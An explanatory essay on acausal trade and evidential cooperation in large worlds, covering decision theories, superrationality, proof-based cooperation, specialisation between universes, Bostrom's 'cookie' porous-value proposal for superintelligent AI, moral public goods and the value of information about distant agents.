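# How Distant Agents Value Information and Goods in Acausal Trade

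## How two agents could trade without contact

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of exchange between agents who can never communicate or affect one another. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do likewise. Each must base that expectation on reasoning about what kind of agent the other is and what such an agent would choose. The two might live in galaxies too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or in separate universes, if any exist. Philosophers, computer scientists and contributors to the web forum LessWrong have worked on the idea since the 1980s, mostly within decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. No one has observed such a trade, and neither agent could ever check whether the other had done its part.

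The word "trade" is slightly misleading because nothing changes hands. A distant agent can gain only from changes here that it cares about, such as less suffering or more art.

### A dilemma between near-copies

Suppose someone duplicates a person almost perfectly and puts the two near-copies in separate sealed rooms. Each can pay 1 unit, and if it does, the other receives 10. They choose once, without talking, and each cares only about its own total. One agent's results look like this:

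| | The other pays | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 9 | −1 |
| The agent refuses | 10 | 0 |

Refusing scores exactly 1 more than cooperating in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents reason column by column, they both refuse and get 0 each, when they could have had 9 each if both had cooperated.

Reasoning column by column treats the other agent's choice as unconnected to one's own, which is odd when the agents are copies. Two exact, deterministic copies with the same inputs cannot choose differently, so the payoffs of 10 and −1 never occur, leaving only 9 and 0. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent may treat this as a reason to pay.

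An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act that causes the best expected results. Suppose paying costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 10, and let r be the agent's estimate of the chance that the other pays. Its own choice doesn't affect r, so paying is worth 10r − 1 and refusing is worth 10r. It therefore refuses whatever r is, even if the other agent is an exact copy. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that a CDT agent who learns today that it will be copied tonight has a causal reason to bind itself to pay, because the copy will inherit the commitment. This reason doesn't apply when the other agent already exists on the far side of the universe.

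An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are and will be. It needs two estimates: p, the chance that the other agent pays given that it pays itself, and q, the chance that the other pays given that it refuses. Paying is worth 10p − 1 and refusing is worth 10q, so the agent pays when p − q is greater than 0.1. This difference is the agent's acausal influence, the amount by which choosing to pay raises its own estimate that the other pays, without causing the other to pay. With a near-copy, p might be 0.95 and q 0.05, so paying is worth 8.5 and refusing 0.5, and the agent pays. With a stranger for whom p is 0.52 and q is 0.48, paying is worth 4.2 and refusing 4.8, so it refuses.

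An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps to the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Oesterheld describes a standard example in which an almost perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. A UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, whereas an agent that does the best it can from that point keeps its $100.

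In the copy dilemma, neither agent observes anything before choosing, so EDT and UDT agents both pay. If an EDT agent first receives a reliable report of the other's decision, it refuses to pay, because its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the other. A UDT agent with the same report still pays, provided that it and its near-copy would both have settled beforehand on a policy of paying regardless of reports.

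It also matters where the other copy is. If it is in the next room, the two will meet afterwards and can share the winnings or bear a grudge, so an agent who expects this has everyday reasons to pay. If the copy is in the next universe, they will never meet, and the link between their choices has to provide the whole reason to pay. Examples that make acausal trade feel natural often include some causal contact. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects for this reason to an example in which a person sets out an apple, and a descendant of a civilisation that wanted apples there later gives to charity. The person cannot start or verify the exchange, but the descendant does check for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. The commenter's doubts concern trades that are acausal in both directions, where nobody ever checks anything. The objection seems right as far as it goes,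 since intuitions from the apple example do not carry over to trade between universes, which needs a separate argument.

### What could link the two choices

Similarity of reasoning, prediction and simulation could each do it, and they demand different knowledge of the other party.

Similarity demands the least of the agents, because near-copies need to know only that they think alike. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). In his example, two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, with no "sympathetic magic" between them, because arithmetic is the same in both places. He argued that if reasoning determines what to do in a symmetric dilemma, it leads everyone who reasons well to the same choice. Each player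 should therefore make the choice that would turn out better if everyone made it. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do the same.

A player can't gain by following the argument to the end and then refusing at the last moment to keep the 10, because the decision to refuse is part of the reasoning too. Whatever persuades one player to refuse also persuades its counterpart, and both get 0. Oesterheld makes the same point with a player called Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Every other player has exactly parallel reasons to want an exception for its own name.

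Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends by letter, with real money from the magazine. Universal cooperation would have paid each of them $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even among the cooperators whose reasons he reports, most had not followed his argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality. Superrationality concerns what ideal reasoners would do, so the result does not refute it, but it suggests that being bright and knowing that the others are bright is far from enough to make people reason alike.

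Prediction can work between agents who are nothing like each other. Each agent has a model of the other, perhaps its source code, and cooperates if and only if the other does. Oesterheld describes how this can lead to an infinite regress, because to predict the second agent, the first must predict what the second expects the first to do, and so on. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues showed how computer programs can avoid this regress by reasoning about what they can prove about each other. Earlier programs, called CliqueBots, cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so any small difference in the code prevented cooperation. The newer programs can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

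The simplest program of this type cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by the theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate. This method requires access to the other agent's code, which agents in different universes do not have and would have to guess.

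An agent can also simulate the other, or its whole civilisation, in enough detail to show what it would choose, and act on the result instead of on a proof. This too can lead to a regress, since a faithful simulation of an agent that simulates others contains further simulations. But if one agent can watch what the other does, only the watched agent needs a model of its partner. Simulation can even give a CDT agent a reason to trade. If the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and would care about the original's winnings in either case, its choice might cause those winnings.

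Some writers reserve the term "acausal trade" for agents who predict or simulate each other, and treat cooperation through similarity as a related but separate idea. Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know already implies that they are linked, so neither has to model the other. The broad usage is more convenient because all these agents must decide what to do for a partner they will never meet.

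### From one copy to very many strangers

Nobody on Earth can point to a near-copy of themselves in another universe, so Oesterheld's proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), relies on large numbers of agents instead. Several theories in cosmology and physics imply a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that it contains enormous numbers of agents, some of whom reason about dilemmas like this one much as a human would. An agent that promotes the values of these distant agents when doing so requires little sacrifice gains evidence that they do the same for its values. The agent it helps need not be the one that helps it, as long as all of them reason alike about whom to help.

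ECL needs many agents because acausal influence weakens as agents become less alike. Oesterheld starts with exact copies and then considers small differences. One copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads its instructions in a different typeface. These differences don't affect the copies' reasoning, so the influence stays strong. It weakens as differences affect the considerations on which the agents base their decisions, and at the extreme it disappears. For example, an agent who cooperates because of the superrational argument learns nothing from that choice about what people who find the argument silly will do.

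A small influence over each agent can still add up. In Oesterheld's example, 99.99% of agents have no link with one's choice, but a billion do, and one's cooperating raises the probability that each of these cooperates by 1 percentage point. One should then expect ten million more cooperators. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Oesterheld acknowledges this and suspects that there is no simple general account of how different agents' decisions correlate.

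Adding up influence is not enough, either, because some of it works against the agent. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, puts the idea into game theory and brings this out. In a very large population, what an agent does for its own values with its own hands is a negligible part of the total. What counts is what everyone else does, including the many agents who share its values and who will also give something up if it does. Let s be the weight that the agent's beliefs give to agents with its own values, L what its values lose when one of those agents compromises, and G what they gain when an agent with different values does. With only two sets of values in play, Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile compromise comes to

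(1 − s) × G ≥ s × L.

With the copy dilemma's payoffs, where L is 1 and G is 10, agents with different values must carry at least one-eleventh of the weight for trade to work. If s is 1, no trade is possible. The exact copy made the dilemma persuasive, but it is a poor trading partner when agents care about the state of the world instead of their own winnings, because it already wants the same things. A good partner reasons the same way but wants something different. I don't think we can tell from the copy case alone whether many such agents exist.

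Oesterheld answers that how an agent makes decisions does not determine what it values, so two agents can both follow EDT and want entirely different things. Suitable trading partners are therefore possible, but this does not show how strongly their decisions are linked. An agent's decisions may well be more strongly linked to those of agents who share its values.

### A disputed idea

Drescher developed Hofstadter's argument at greater length in *Good and Real* (2006), under the name "subjunctive reciprocity". Much of the later development took place on forums, where LessWrong contributors extended the argument to agents who merely predict one another. Only a few researchers work on ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists papers and posts up to 2025 in its *Overview* and adds that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

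Many philosophers would reject the first step. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of the agent's choice. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% endorsed the choice that CDT recommends and about 20% endorsed the alternative. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT. If CDT is right, nobody has a reason to give up anything in trade with an agent in another universe, barring complications such as simulation.

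Experiments cannot settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because their defenders disagree about what would have happened if an agent had refused to cooperate. When two copies cooperate and each gets 9, an EDT agent takes this as support for cooperating. A defender of CDT replies that the other copy would have cooperated anyway, so refusing would have brought 10.

If some agents do reason in one of these ways, each must act on beliefs about partners it will never hear from. The more accurate those beliefs are, the better it can tell whom to help and how. One speaker in the dialogue *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that a trader would simulate our world to learn about its partners. A sceptic replies that someone might equally simulate it for entertainment or social science. But real partners can't send each other information or goods, which raises the question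 of what information about a distant agent, or goods from one, could be worth.

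## Goods that are valued where they are made

An agent can gain from something it will never receive if it cares about what exists far away. People already have such preferences. Someone who leaves money in her will to protect a rainforest gets what she wanted if the trees remain standing, even though she will never visit them or learn what happened to them. An agent that wants only its own comfort gains nothing from distant goods, so it has no reason to trade for them.

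*Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post, proposes a division of labour between universes. On Earth, division of labour depends on moving goods from the people who make them to the people who want them, and one commenter couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods that nobody can move. The post's author agreed that the proposal depends on people caring about goods in other universes, and reported caring about them a good deal and expecting many others to. The author was then asked how anyone could know that such universes exist, and told that there is little satisfaction in contemplating things one can never encounter.

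The author's answer is enough to show that trade without transport makes sense. The rainforest donor gets no pleasure from trees that outlive her, but she didn't donate for pleasure. The author offers only an expectation about how many agents have preferences like hers about other universes, which is a factual question.

Oesterheld looks for evidence in psychology. He separates people's views about things close to them from their views about distant things, and argues that only the latter matter for this kind of cooperation. For example, many people who would legalise cannabis would feel uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter smoked it regularly. A distant agent that wants to please them should go by their view on legalisation, because its world is far from their families. Oesterheld admits that there is little research on how people care about alien civilisations, and he notes that attitudes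 towards distant things tend to be weaker. Weak preferences make trade harder, because an agent that gives a distant painting a tenth of the weight of a local one needs more than ten distant paintings to benefit from giving up one local painting.

### Making what strangers want

Gains of that size are possible if universes differ greatly in what they are suited to producing, as they might if their laws of physics differ. *Universes can specialize* describes an agent whose utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome, is linear in "widgets", so that the millionth widget is worth as much as the first. Our universe might be poorly suited to making widgets but very well suited to making "diamonds", which other agents value. If those agents live somewhere well suited to making widgets, both sides do better when each makes what the other wants.

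This can work even if one universe is better for making everything. Economists call the principle comparative advantage, and some invented figures show how it applies here. Suppose the widget-lovers have 100 units of resources and the diamond-lovers have 600, and one unit makes either of the following:

| | Widgets | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| In the widget-lovers' universe | 10 | 40 |
| In the diamond-lovers' universe | 2 | 4 |

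If each group makes only what it values, there will be 1,000 widgets and 2,400 diamonds. If each makes what the other values, there will be 1,200 widgets and 4,000 diamonds. This increases both totals because the resources needed for one widget could make four diamonds in the widget-lovers' universe but only two in the other. Both groups gain only if they care enough about distant goods. If the widget-lovers gave distant widgets half weight, the 1,200 would be worth only 600 local ones to them, and they would do better to keep making their own.

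Without a difference in productivity, trade may bring no gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. They reason identically, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Each ton of staples the queen makes means one less ton of paperclips, and the king faces the same tradeoff in reverse, so even perfectly linked decisions bring them no benefit. Oesterheld also describes a civilisation of mathematicians who value new mathematical knowledge above everything and are better at mathematics than anyone else in the multiverse. Outsiders can hardly help them, since the mathematicians have probably already proved whatever an outsider could prove.

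As with ECL in general, partners don't have to match up in pairs. Suppose the widget-lovers live where diamonds are easy to make, the diamond-lovers live where songs are easy to make, and the song-lovers live where widgets are easy to make. No two of these groups can usefully swap, but all three gain if each makes what is easy to make in its universe. *Universes can specialize* describes this as earning credit from the diamond-lovers and spending it elsewhere in the multiverse. Nobody keeps track of the credit, so each agent has to work out what a general arrangement would require of it and expect agents elsewhere to do the same. *Universes can specialize* also supposes that mature civilisations would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, and would cooperate only with those who cooperate. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* also gives less weight to one-on-one trades than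 to norms that many parties could share.

The author concludes that, if all this works, our universe will end up mostly full of whatever it is best at making for the others. Two researchers gave the author off-the-cuff reactions. Anthony DiGiovanni's impression was that people working on acausal trade already accepted specialisation as a baseline, though other considerations might lead them to depart from it. Emery Cooper found strong specialisation plausible between universes with different physics, but also expected compromise goods to matter a great deal. Many value systems concern groups of complex minds, for example, so one population of such minds might largely satisfy several of them. The author doubts that rigid goals such as maximising paperclips and maximising staples leave much room for compromise.

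Oesterheld expects less specialisation, at least at humanity's present stage. Agents with very different final goals often need the same things first, such as money and political influence. As a result, few agents are much better placed to serve their own values than someone else's.

### What competition does to the price

A supplier gains little by making something that a distant agent badly wants if other suppliers could make it just as easily. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of Alice, who greatly values having one particular QR code somewhere in our universe. Anyone here could make it, so if one supplier asks for a large favour in return, others who are interested in trading will settle for less, until Alice has to give only about as much as the code takes to make. Suppose she would give up a million units of resources for the code and making it takes one unit. She gives up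 about one unit and keeps almost the whole gain from the trade. A supplier can earn more only by offering something that other suppliers would find harder to make.

This argument comes from ordinary markets, where a seller who cuts prices can see whether customers arrive. Alice and her suppliers can only predict one another. The suppliers may also reason alike, which could weaken the competition. A supplier following EDT would have to treat its own willingness to undercut as evidence that its rivals will undercut too, so it might hold out for a higher price. The correlation that makes acausal trade possible could therefore also let suppliers act as a cartel, depending on how closely their decisions are linked.

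### Trading or sharing a goal

*Universes can specialize* questions whether a market is the right model. Everyone might instead adopt a single compromise utility function that combines all their values, and maximise it wherever they are. Nobody would then earn or spend credit. Each agent would make whichever good scores highest in the shared function per unit of its own resources, without having to compare its universe's productivity with that of others. The paper suggests that comparative advantage might not matter.

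The weights in the shared function would affect what each universe should make and whether both groups gain, as the widget and diamond figures show. If a widget and a diamond count equally, both universes should make diamonds, yielding 6,400 diamonds and no widgets. The widget-lovers would then be worse off than if they had stayed out. If a widget counts as much as three diamonds, the widget-lovers' universe should still make diamonds, but the diamond-lovers' universe should switch to widgets, and both groups gain. The weights therefore play much the same role as prices in a market.

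Oesterheld, who favours a shared utility function, bases its form on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so an agent could satisfy it by putting all the weight on its own values. Oesterheld argues for weights that give every participant the same expected gain. He points out that if agents instead rescaled each utility function to run from 0 to 1 and added them up, some would have no reason to join. For example, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would spend half of her resources on his wishes and get little back.

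Nguyen and Aldred recommend a simpler rule in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024). An agent should benefit the values of other ECL participants whenever it can do so more efficiently than it can benefit its own. The rule is easy to apply when the difference is enormous. In closer cases it needs weights too, because without them the agent cannot tell whether forty diamonds are a more efficient use of resources than ten widgets.

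If what happens in each universe adds separately to everyone's utility, each agent can maximise the shared function at home without knowing what anyone else is doing. Oesterheld gives an example where this fails. An agent might want at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to exist somewhere in the multiverse, and not care about further proofs. Whether anyone should work on one for this agent's sake then depends on whether someone else has already succeeded. Knowledge is especially likely to cause this problem, because a copy often adds nothing for an agent who only wants the answer to exist. Happy lives and works of art are easier to supply without coordination if more of them is always better.

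Some arrangements look even less like a market. *Universes can specialize* suggests that agents might keep to deals that would have looked good before they knew which universe they would live in. One such deal would shift some influence from agents in especially valuable universes to the rest. An agent in a valuable universe has no reason to agree to this deal once it knows where it lives, but a UDT agent would honour it if the policy looked best beforehand.

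### The cookie

Some goods take up so little room that an agent can supply them and still use almost all its resources for itself. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) bases a proposal on such goods. He worries that people may create a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, before they know how to give it good values. As a fallback, he suggests giving it a goal that would give it reason to trade with alien AIs, in the hope that some of them care about beings like us.

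He calls such a goal a porous value. It concerns what happens across a very large volume, but the agents in each part of that volume can do everything possible there to satisfy it using few resources. In his example, our AI wants at least one "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte data file, in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. Our AI can't make cookies in other Hubble volumes, but AIs that live there can, and in return it gives them some influence over what it does here. An alien AI that wished us well could use its influence to have our AI help the people around it. Our AI can adapt this help to local circumstances, even though the alien AI may know nothing about the particular people on Earth.

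Bostrom adds the porous value to the AI's main goal with the formula

U = U₁(1 + gU₂) + eU₂, for U₁ at or above 0.

Here U₁ measures success at the main goal, which might be making paperclips if the programmers made a mistake. U₂ runs from 0 to 1 and measures success with cookies, for instance as the fraction of alien AIs that have built one. The weight g sets how much cookies matter, and e is a tiny number that ensures the AI still values them when U₁ is 0. If U₁ is negative, Bostrom uses a modified version so that cookies still count as an improvement.

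Because U₂ multiplies U₁, the more the AI owns, the more it will give up for cookies. If g is 0.1 and U₁ is proportional to the number of galaxies the AI uses for its main goal, then getting a cookie from every alien AI instead of none raises U by 10%. The AI would give up at most one-eleventh of its galaxies for that.

In Bostrom's numerical example, a paperclip-maximising AI has 10¹¹ galaxies, and trade would persuade 1% of alien AIs to build a cookie when otherwise none would. With g at 0.1, this multiplies the value of each remaining galaxy by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.001. If the AI gives up x galaxies in return, it breaks even when

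(10¹¹ − x) × 1.001 = 10¹¹,

which makes x about 10⁸, or a hundred million galaxies. Bostrom prints 10⁹, which is ten times too many. His figure would be about right if g were 1, or if 10% of alien AIs built cookies.

Bostrom then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gain, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have only 1% of the decision power within that group. Together these assumptions divide the number of galaxies by a million. Starting from 10⁹ galaxies, he concludes that a thousand would be set aside for humans, but the corrected figure is about a hundred.

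The error does little to weaken his argument, which relies on some human values needing only modest resources. A hundred galaxies would satisfy those values many times over. His assumption that the other alien AIs are on balance indifferent to humans matters much more. If many of them wanted to harm us, trading them influence over our AI could be far worse than letting it make paperclips.

The plan can also fail because of how the AI counts cookies. Suppose U₂ is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence. Then no amount of trade can raise U₂ above 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the AI won't give up anything for it. Counting the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie avoids this, but an alien AI could then increase its influence by making copies of itself. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only superintelligences that no other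 superintelligence helped create.

A good cookie has to meet four main conditions. It must take a superintelligence few resources to build, or the partners waste much of their gain on an object with no value in itself. It must be easy for human programmers to specify, since they have to write it into the AI's goals. It must be hard for another human-level civilisation to find, because such a civilisation might make cookies by accident or have little to offer in return. And a superintelligence must be able to guess what it is, since nobody can send it a description. Bostrom adds that cookies shouldn't arise as a side effect of other work.

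A recipe that is obscure to a civilisation like ours but obvious to a superintelligence may be hard to find. Bostrom proposes something like a semi-obscure Schelling point. A Schelling point is a choice that separate parties can settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The superintelligence wouldn't need to identify the recipe exactly. If each cookie took no more resources to make than a floppy disk, a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different kinds and cover every plausible guess, while a human-level civilisation couldn't. The plausible guesses therefore only have to be few enough for a superintelligence to make them all and too many for a civilisation like ours to do so. Bostrom gives no example of a data file that would qualify.

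Competition causes trouble here too, but the result differs from Alice's case. Bostrom's AI has a limited amount of influence to give away, and each alien AI's share shrinks as more of them make cookies. In a large enough population, a share is worth no more than the resources needed to make one cookie. Alice keeps the gain from her trade because she wants a single QR code, so only one supplier needs to use any resources. Bostrom's AI wants cookies from everyone, and making them all uses up the gain. His remedy is to have the AI care only about cookies from a fixed number of the nearest alien AIs, which he calls its catchment area.

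In her comment on specialisation, Cooper expected porous values to account for a significant part of the value that acausal trade achieves, but not of the resources it uses.

### Goods that almost everyone wants

Many agents already want some goods, unlike a cookie, which nobody wants until someone builds an AI to want it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) concerns things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Everyone who cares about a moral public good gains when it exists, wherever it is and whoever paid for it.

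Forethought, a research organisation, asks readers to imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a stand-in for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values consensium only a thousandth as much as their own simulations and barely cares about other people's simulations. If they choose independently, they all choose simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it at a thousandth of the value per galaxy, for a total of 1,000.

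Swapping personal favourites produces much smaller gains in this setting. Forethought points out that two people with linear values can at most double what they get, even if they make both galaxies nearly perfect for both of them. A hundredfold gain would require a design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once. This limit holds only if every galaxy is equally good for every purpose. Between universes with different physics, the gains from specialisation could be much larger. But consensium requires less knowledge of one's partners. An agent who makes diamonds for strangers must know that they want diamonds, whereas an agent who makes consensium already values it and only has to know that others do too.

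Among people in the same world, the obvious obstacle is free-riding. Each of the million would most like to make simulations while the other 999,999 make consensium. Forethought thinks governments with the power to tax are the best available solution. ECL removes the temptation, because an agent who chooses simulations gains evidence that everyone who reasons the same way is choosing them too. It can also give a dictator a reason to make consensium, even one who controls all of Earth's resources and has nobody on Earth to trade with.

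Forethought measures how good the deal is by dividing the number of correlated agents who share the consensus values by the number who share the agent's personal ones. Suppose ten thousand correlated agents share all of an agent's values, and a billion others share only its liking for consensium. The ratio is about 100,000, so making consensium is the better choice even if the agent values it a thousandth as much as simulations. Forethought adds that a proper calculation would weight each agent by how strongly its decisions correlate with the agent's own, which can reverse the answer. If the agent's choice raises the probability of a matching choice by 0.9 for the ten thousand but only 0.0001 for the billion, the weighted ratio is about 12, and the agent should keep making simulations.

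DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Forethought's contributors disagree about how closely values and decision-making are linked, and so about the size of the multiplier. Purely selfish wants might strengthen the case for making consensium. If an agent's personal goal is its own consumption, even an exact copy doesn't share that goal, because the copy wants to consume things itself. Then all the correlated agents who like consensium count in favour of making it, and only the agent's own consumption counts against.

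A large multiplier may still change nothing, because people may not shift their spending towards whatever gives them the most value per unit, as the argument assumes. Forethought notes that people today often seem to spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes. They rarely give more when they learn that some charities do an enormous amount of good per dollar. If distant agents behave the same way, they won't put more into consensium, even if each unit they spend is evidence that a billion others are spending one too.

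## What a trader must know, and what knowing it is worth

An agent that makes consensium needs to know only that others want it too. Most acausal trades require more knowledge, as an example from Treutlein shows. Alice and Bob live in different universes. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns within each universe, where spending x units on them is worth √(2x) to him.

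If Alice and Bob each spend only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4, so both gain. But they can't communicate, so each has to judge whether the other exists, what it values, what resources it controls, whether it trades, and how strongly their choices correlate.

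### How a mistake spoils the deal

If Alice wrongly decides that Bob exists, she ends up with 8 instead of 10. If she wrongly decides that he doesn't, she stays at 10 and misses the chance of 11.

A mistake about values can hurt both traders. Suppose Alice spends her 2 units on something Bob doesn't want. If he keeps his side of the deal, he is left with the 2 he makes for himself, instead of the 3.2 he would have had alone. If Bob foresaw this, he would keep all 5 of his units, and Alice would lose too. Bob also loses if he wrongly believes Alice has resources to spend, because he gives up 3 units and gets nothing back.

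A trader's resources must also be able to produce something its partner values. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who live in another universe and think about acausal cooperation even more readily than humans do. They care only about Namuhs, not simulations of them, and Namuh bodies need laws of physics slightly different from ours, so we would have nothing to offer them however rich we were.

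Alice also gains nothing from giving if Bob doesn't trade. He might follow CDT and keep his 5 units whatever she does, or he might be so generous that she gets his 3 units whether or not she gives up her 2.

Even if Bob does trade, his choice may correlate only loosely with Alice's. Oesterheld considers a case where each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does. Giving is then worthwhile only if what an agent could receive is worth more than 5/3 of what it gives up. Alice would give up 2 to get 3, which is too little. She expects 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 10.4 if she gives and 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.6 if she doesn't. Evidence about how strong the correlation is could therefore change her decision, though a CDT agent would ignore it.

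ECL requires less knowledge, because the agent a trader helps need not be the one that helps it in return. Oesterheld points out that this applies even to agents who know nothing about our universe. A trader needs only a rough idea of which values are common among agents who reason as it does.

### Working out what strangers value

Oesterheld describes two ways to get an idea of what distant agents value. One is to study people. Those who already accept superrational reasoning would be the most relevant, but they are so few that he would include humans in general. The other is to study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution and the development of artificial minds, and predict what they would produce elsewhere.

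Oesterheld thinks a combination would be easier to work with. A researcher could start with a value that humans hold and ask whether evolution would tend to favour it in other species that build civilisations. If so, the value is probably common, but if it is an accident of human history, it is probably rare. He warns that it is easy to invent stories about why human values must be universal. Researchers would also have to think of values that nobody on Earth holds.

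He applies this approach to people's tendency to think more abstractly about distant things than about nearby ones. Any animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, but planning ahead and living in large societies require abstract thought. Other species that build civilisations may therefore have the same two ways of thinking. Abstract thinking concentrates on the central features of a situation, so their values about distant places might be simpler than their values about home, and easier for strangers to satisfy.

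Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values are fragile, so leaving out one small part can ruin the result. For example, a mind that understood everything about human values except boredom might fill the universe with a single wonderful experience, repeated forever. If alien values are equally fragile, a gift based on a slightly wrong guess about them could be worthless.

Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem. He would much prefer a world of repetitive happiness to one full of suffering, although he admits his own values may influence this judgement. His more important reply is that a trader using ECL doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. A gift that slightly misses one group's values will suit another group if agents' values are spread fairly evenly, but it may suit nobody if those values form small clusters with nothing in between.

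Oesterheld expects moral views to cluster on any one planet, but thinks the clusters are partly accidents of history. On Earth, few people mix the moral views of the Bible with those of the Quran. In a large enough multiverse, there are planets where the Bible makes fasting during Ramadan compulsory. Oesterheld guesses that such mixtures are about as common overall as the combinations found on Earth. If he is right, rough guesses are much more useful, but he can't check.

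A trader must also decide whether to go by what agents want now or by what they would want if they knew more. Oesterheld gives the example of a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a glass, not knowing that the water is poisoned. Most people would refuse her request for her own sake. But a trader could use this kind of reasoning to attribute its own values to everyone else. Oesterheld notices that he is tempted to think environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer, but they might equally think he would want nature left alone if he had spent more time admiring it. He therefore recommends correcting other agents' values only in ways they would approve of, though he acknowledges that these are very hard to identify.

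Oesterheld claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" about the values of distant agents, and he would leave much of the work to our smarter descendants. This seems fair, since his methods might support a guess that many evolved species care about the welfare of others but are unlikely to reveal the exact data file that some alien wants. They would also be less informative if most of the agents who engage in ECL are AIs, a possibility he raises.

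### What an answer is worth

Investigating a partner takes resources, so a trader has to decide how much an answer is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before, not counting the resources used to learn it.

In the simplest trade, an agent that gives loses c and gains a larger benefit b if the partner reciprocates. A partner reciprocates if it gives when the agent gives and not otherwise. Any other partner does the same thing whether or not the agent gives, so the agent loses c by giving to it and achieves nothing. Let p now be the probability that the partner reciprocates, which plays the same role here as acausal influence did in the copy dilemma.

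Without further information, giving is worth pb − c more than not giving. The agent therefore gives if pb is greater than c, and otherwise it keeps its resources and gets 0. With perfect information about whether the partner reciprocates, it would give only to a partner that does, which is worth p(b − c) on average. The value of the information is the difference between these results:

- If pb is less than c, the agent would otherwise have kept its resources, so the information is worth p(b − c).
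- If pb is greater than c, the agent would otherwise have given, so the information is worth p(b − c) − (pb − c), which simplifies to (1 − p)c.

The value is always the smaller of p(b − c) and (1 − p)c. With the copy dilemma's payoffs, c = 1 and b = 10, it comes to:

| Probability that the partner reciprocates | Expected result without information | Expected result with perfect information | Value of the information |
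|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

Information is worth most at p = c/b, here 0.1, where giving and not giving are equally good. Below that point, the agent wouldn't give without information, so information helps only by revealing a good trade, which becomes more likely as p rises. Above that point, the agent would give anyway, so information helps only by saving it from wasting c on a partner that doesn't reciprocate, which becomes less likely as p rises. Information is never worth more than c(1 − c/b), which is less than c. So when a gift takes few resources, the agent should spend even fewer on investigating the recipient.

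The probability p is the chance that the partner exists, wants what the agent can make, has something to offer, is willing to trade, and reasons in a sufficiently similar way. If these five conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance, p is about 0.33. If each has a 63% chance, p is about 0.1, the point where information is most valuable, even though the agent thinks each condition is more likely than not.

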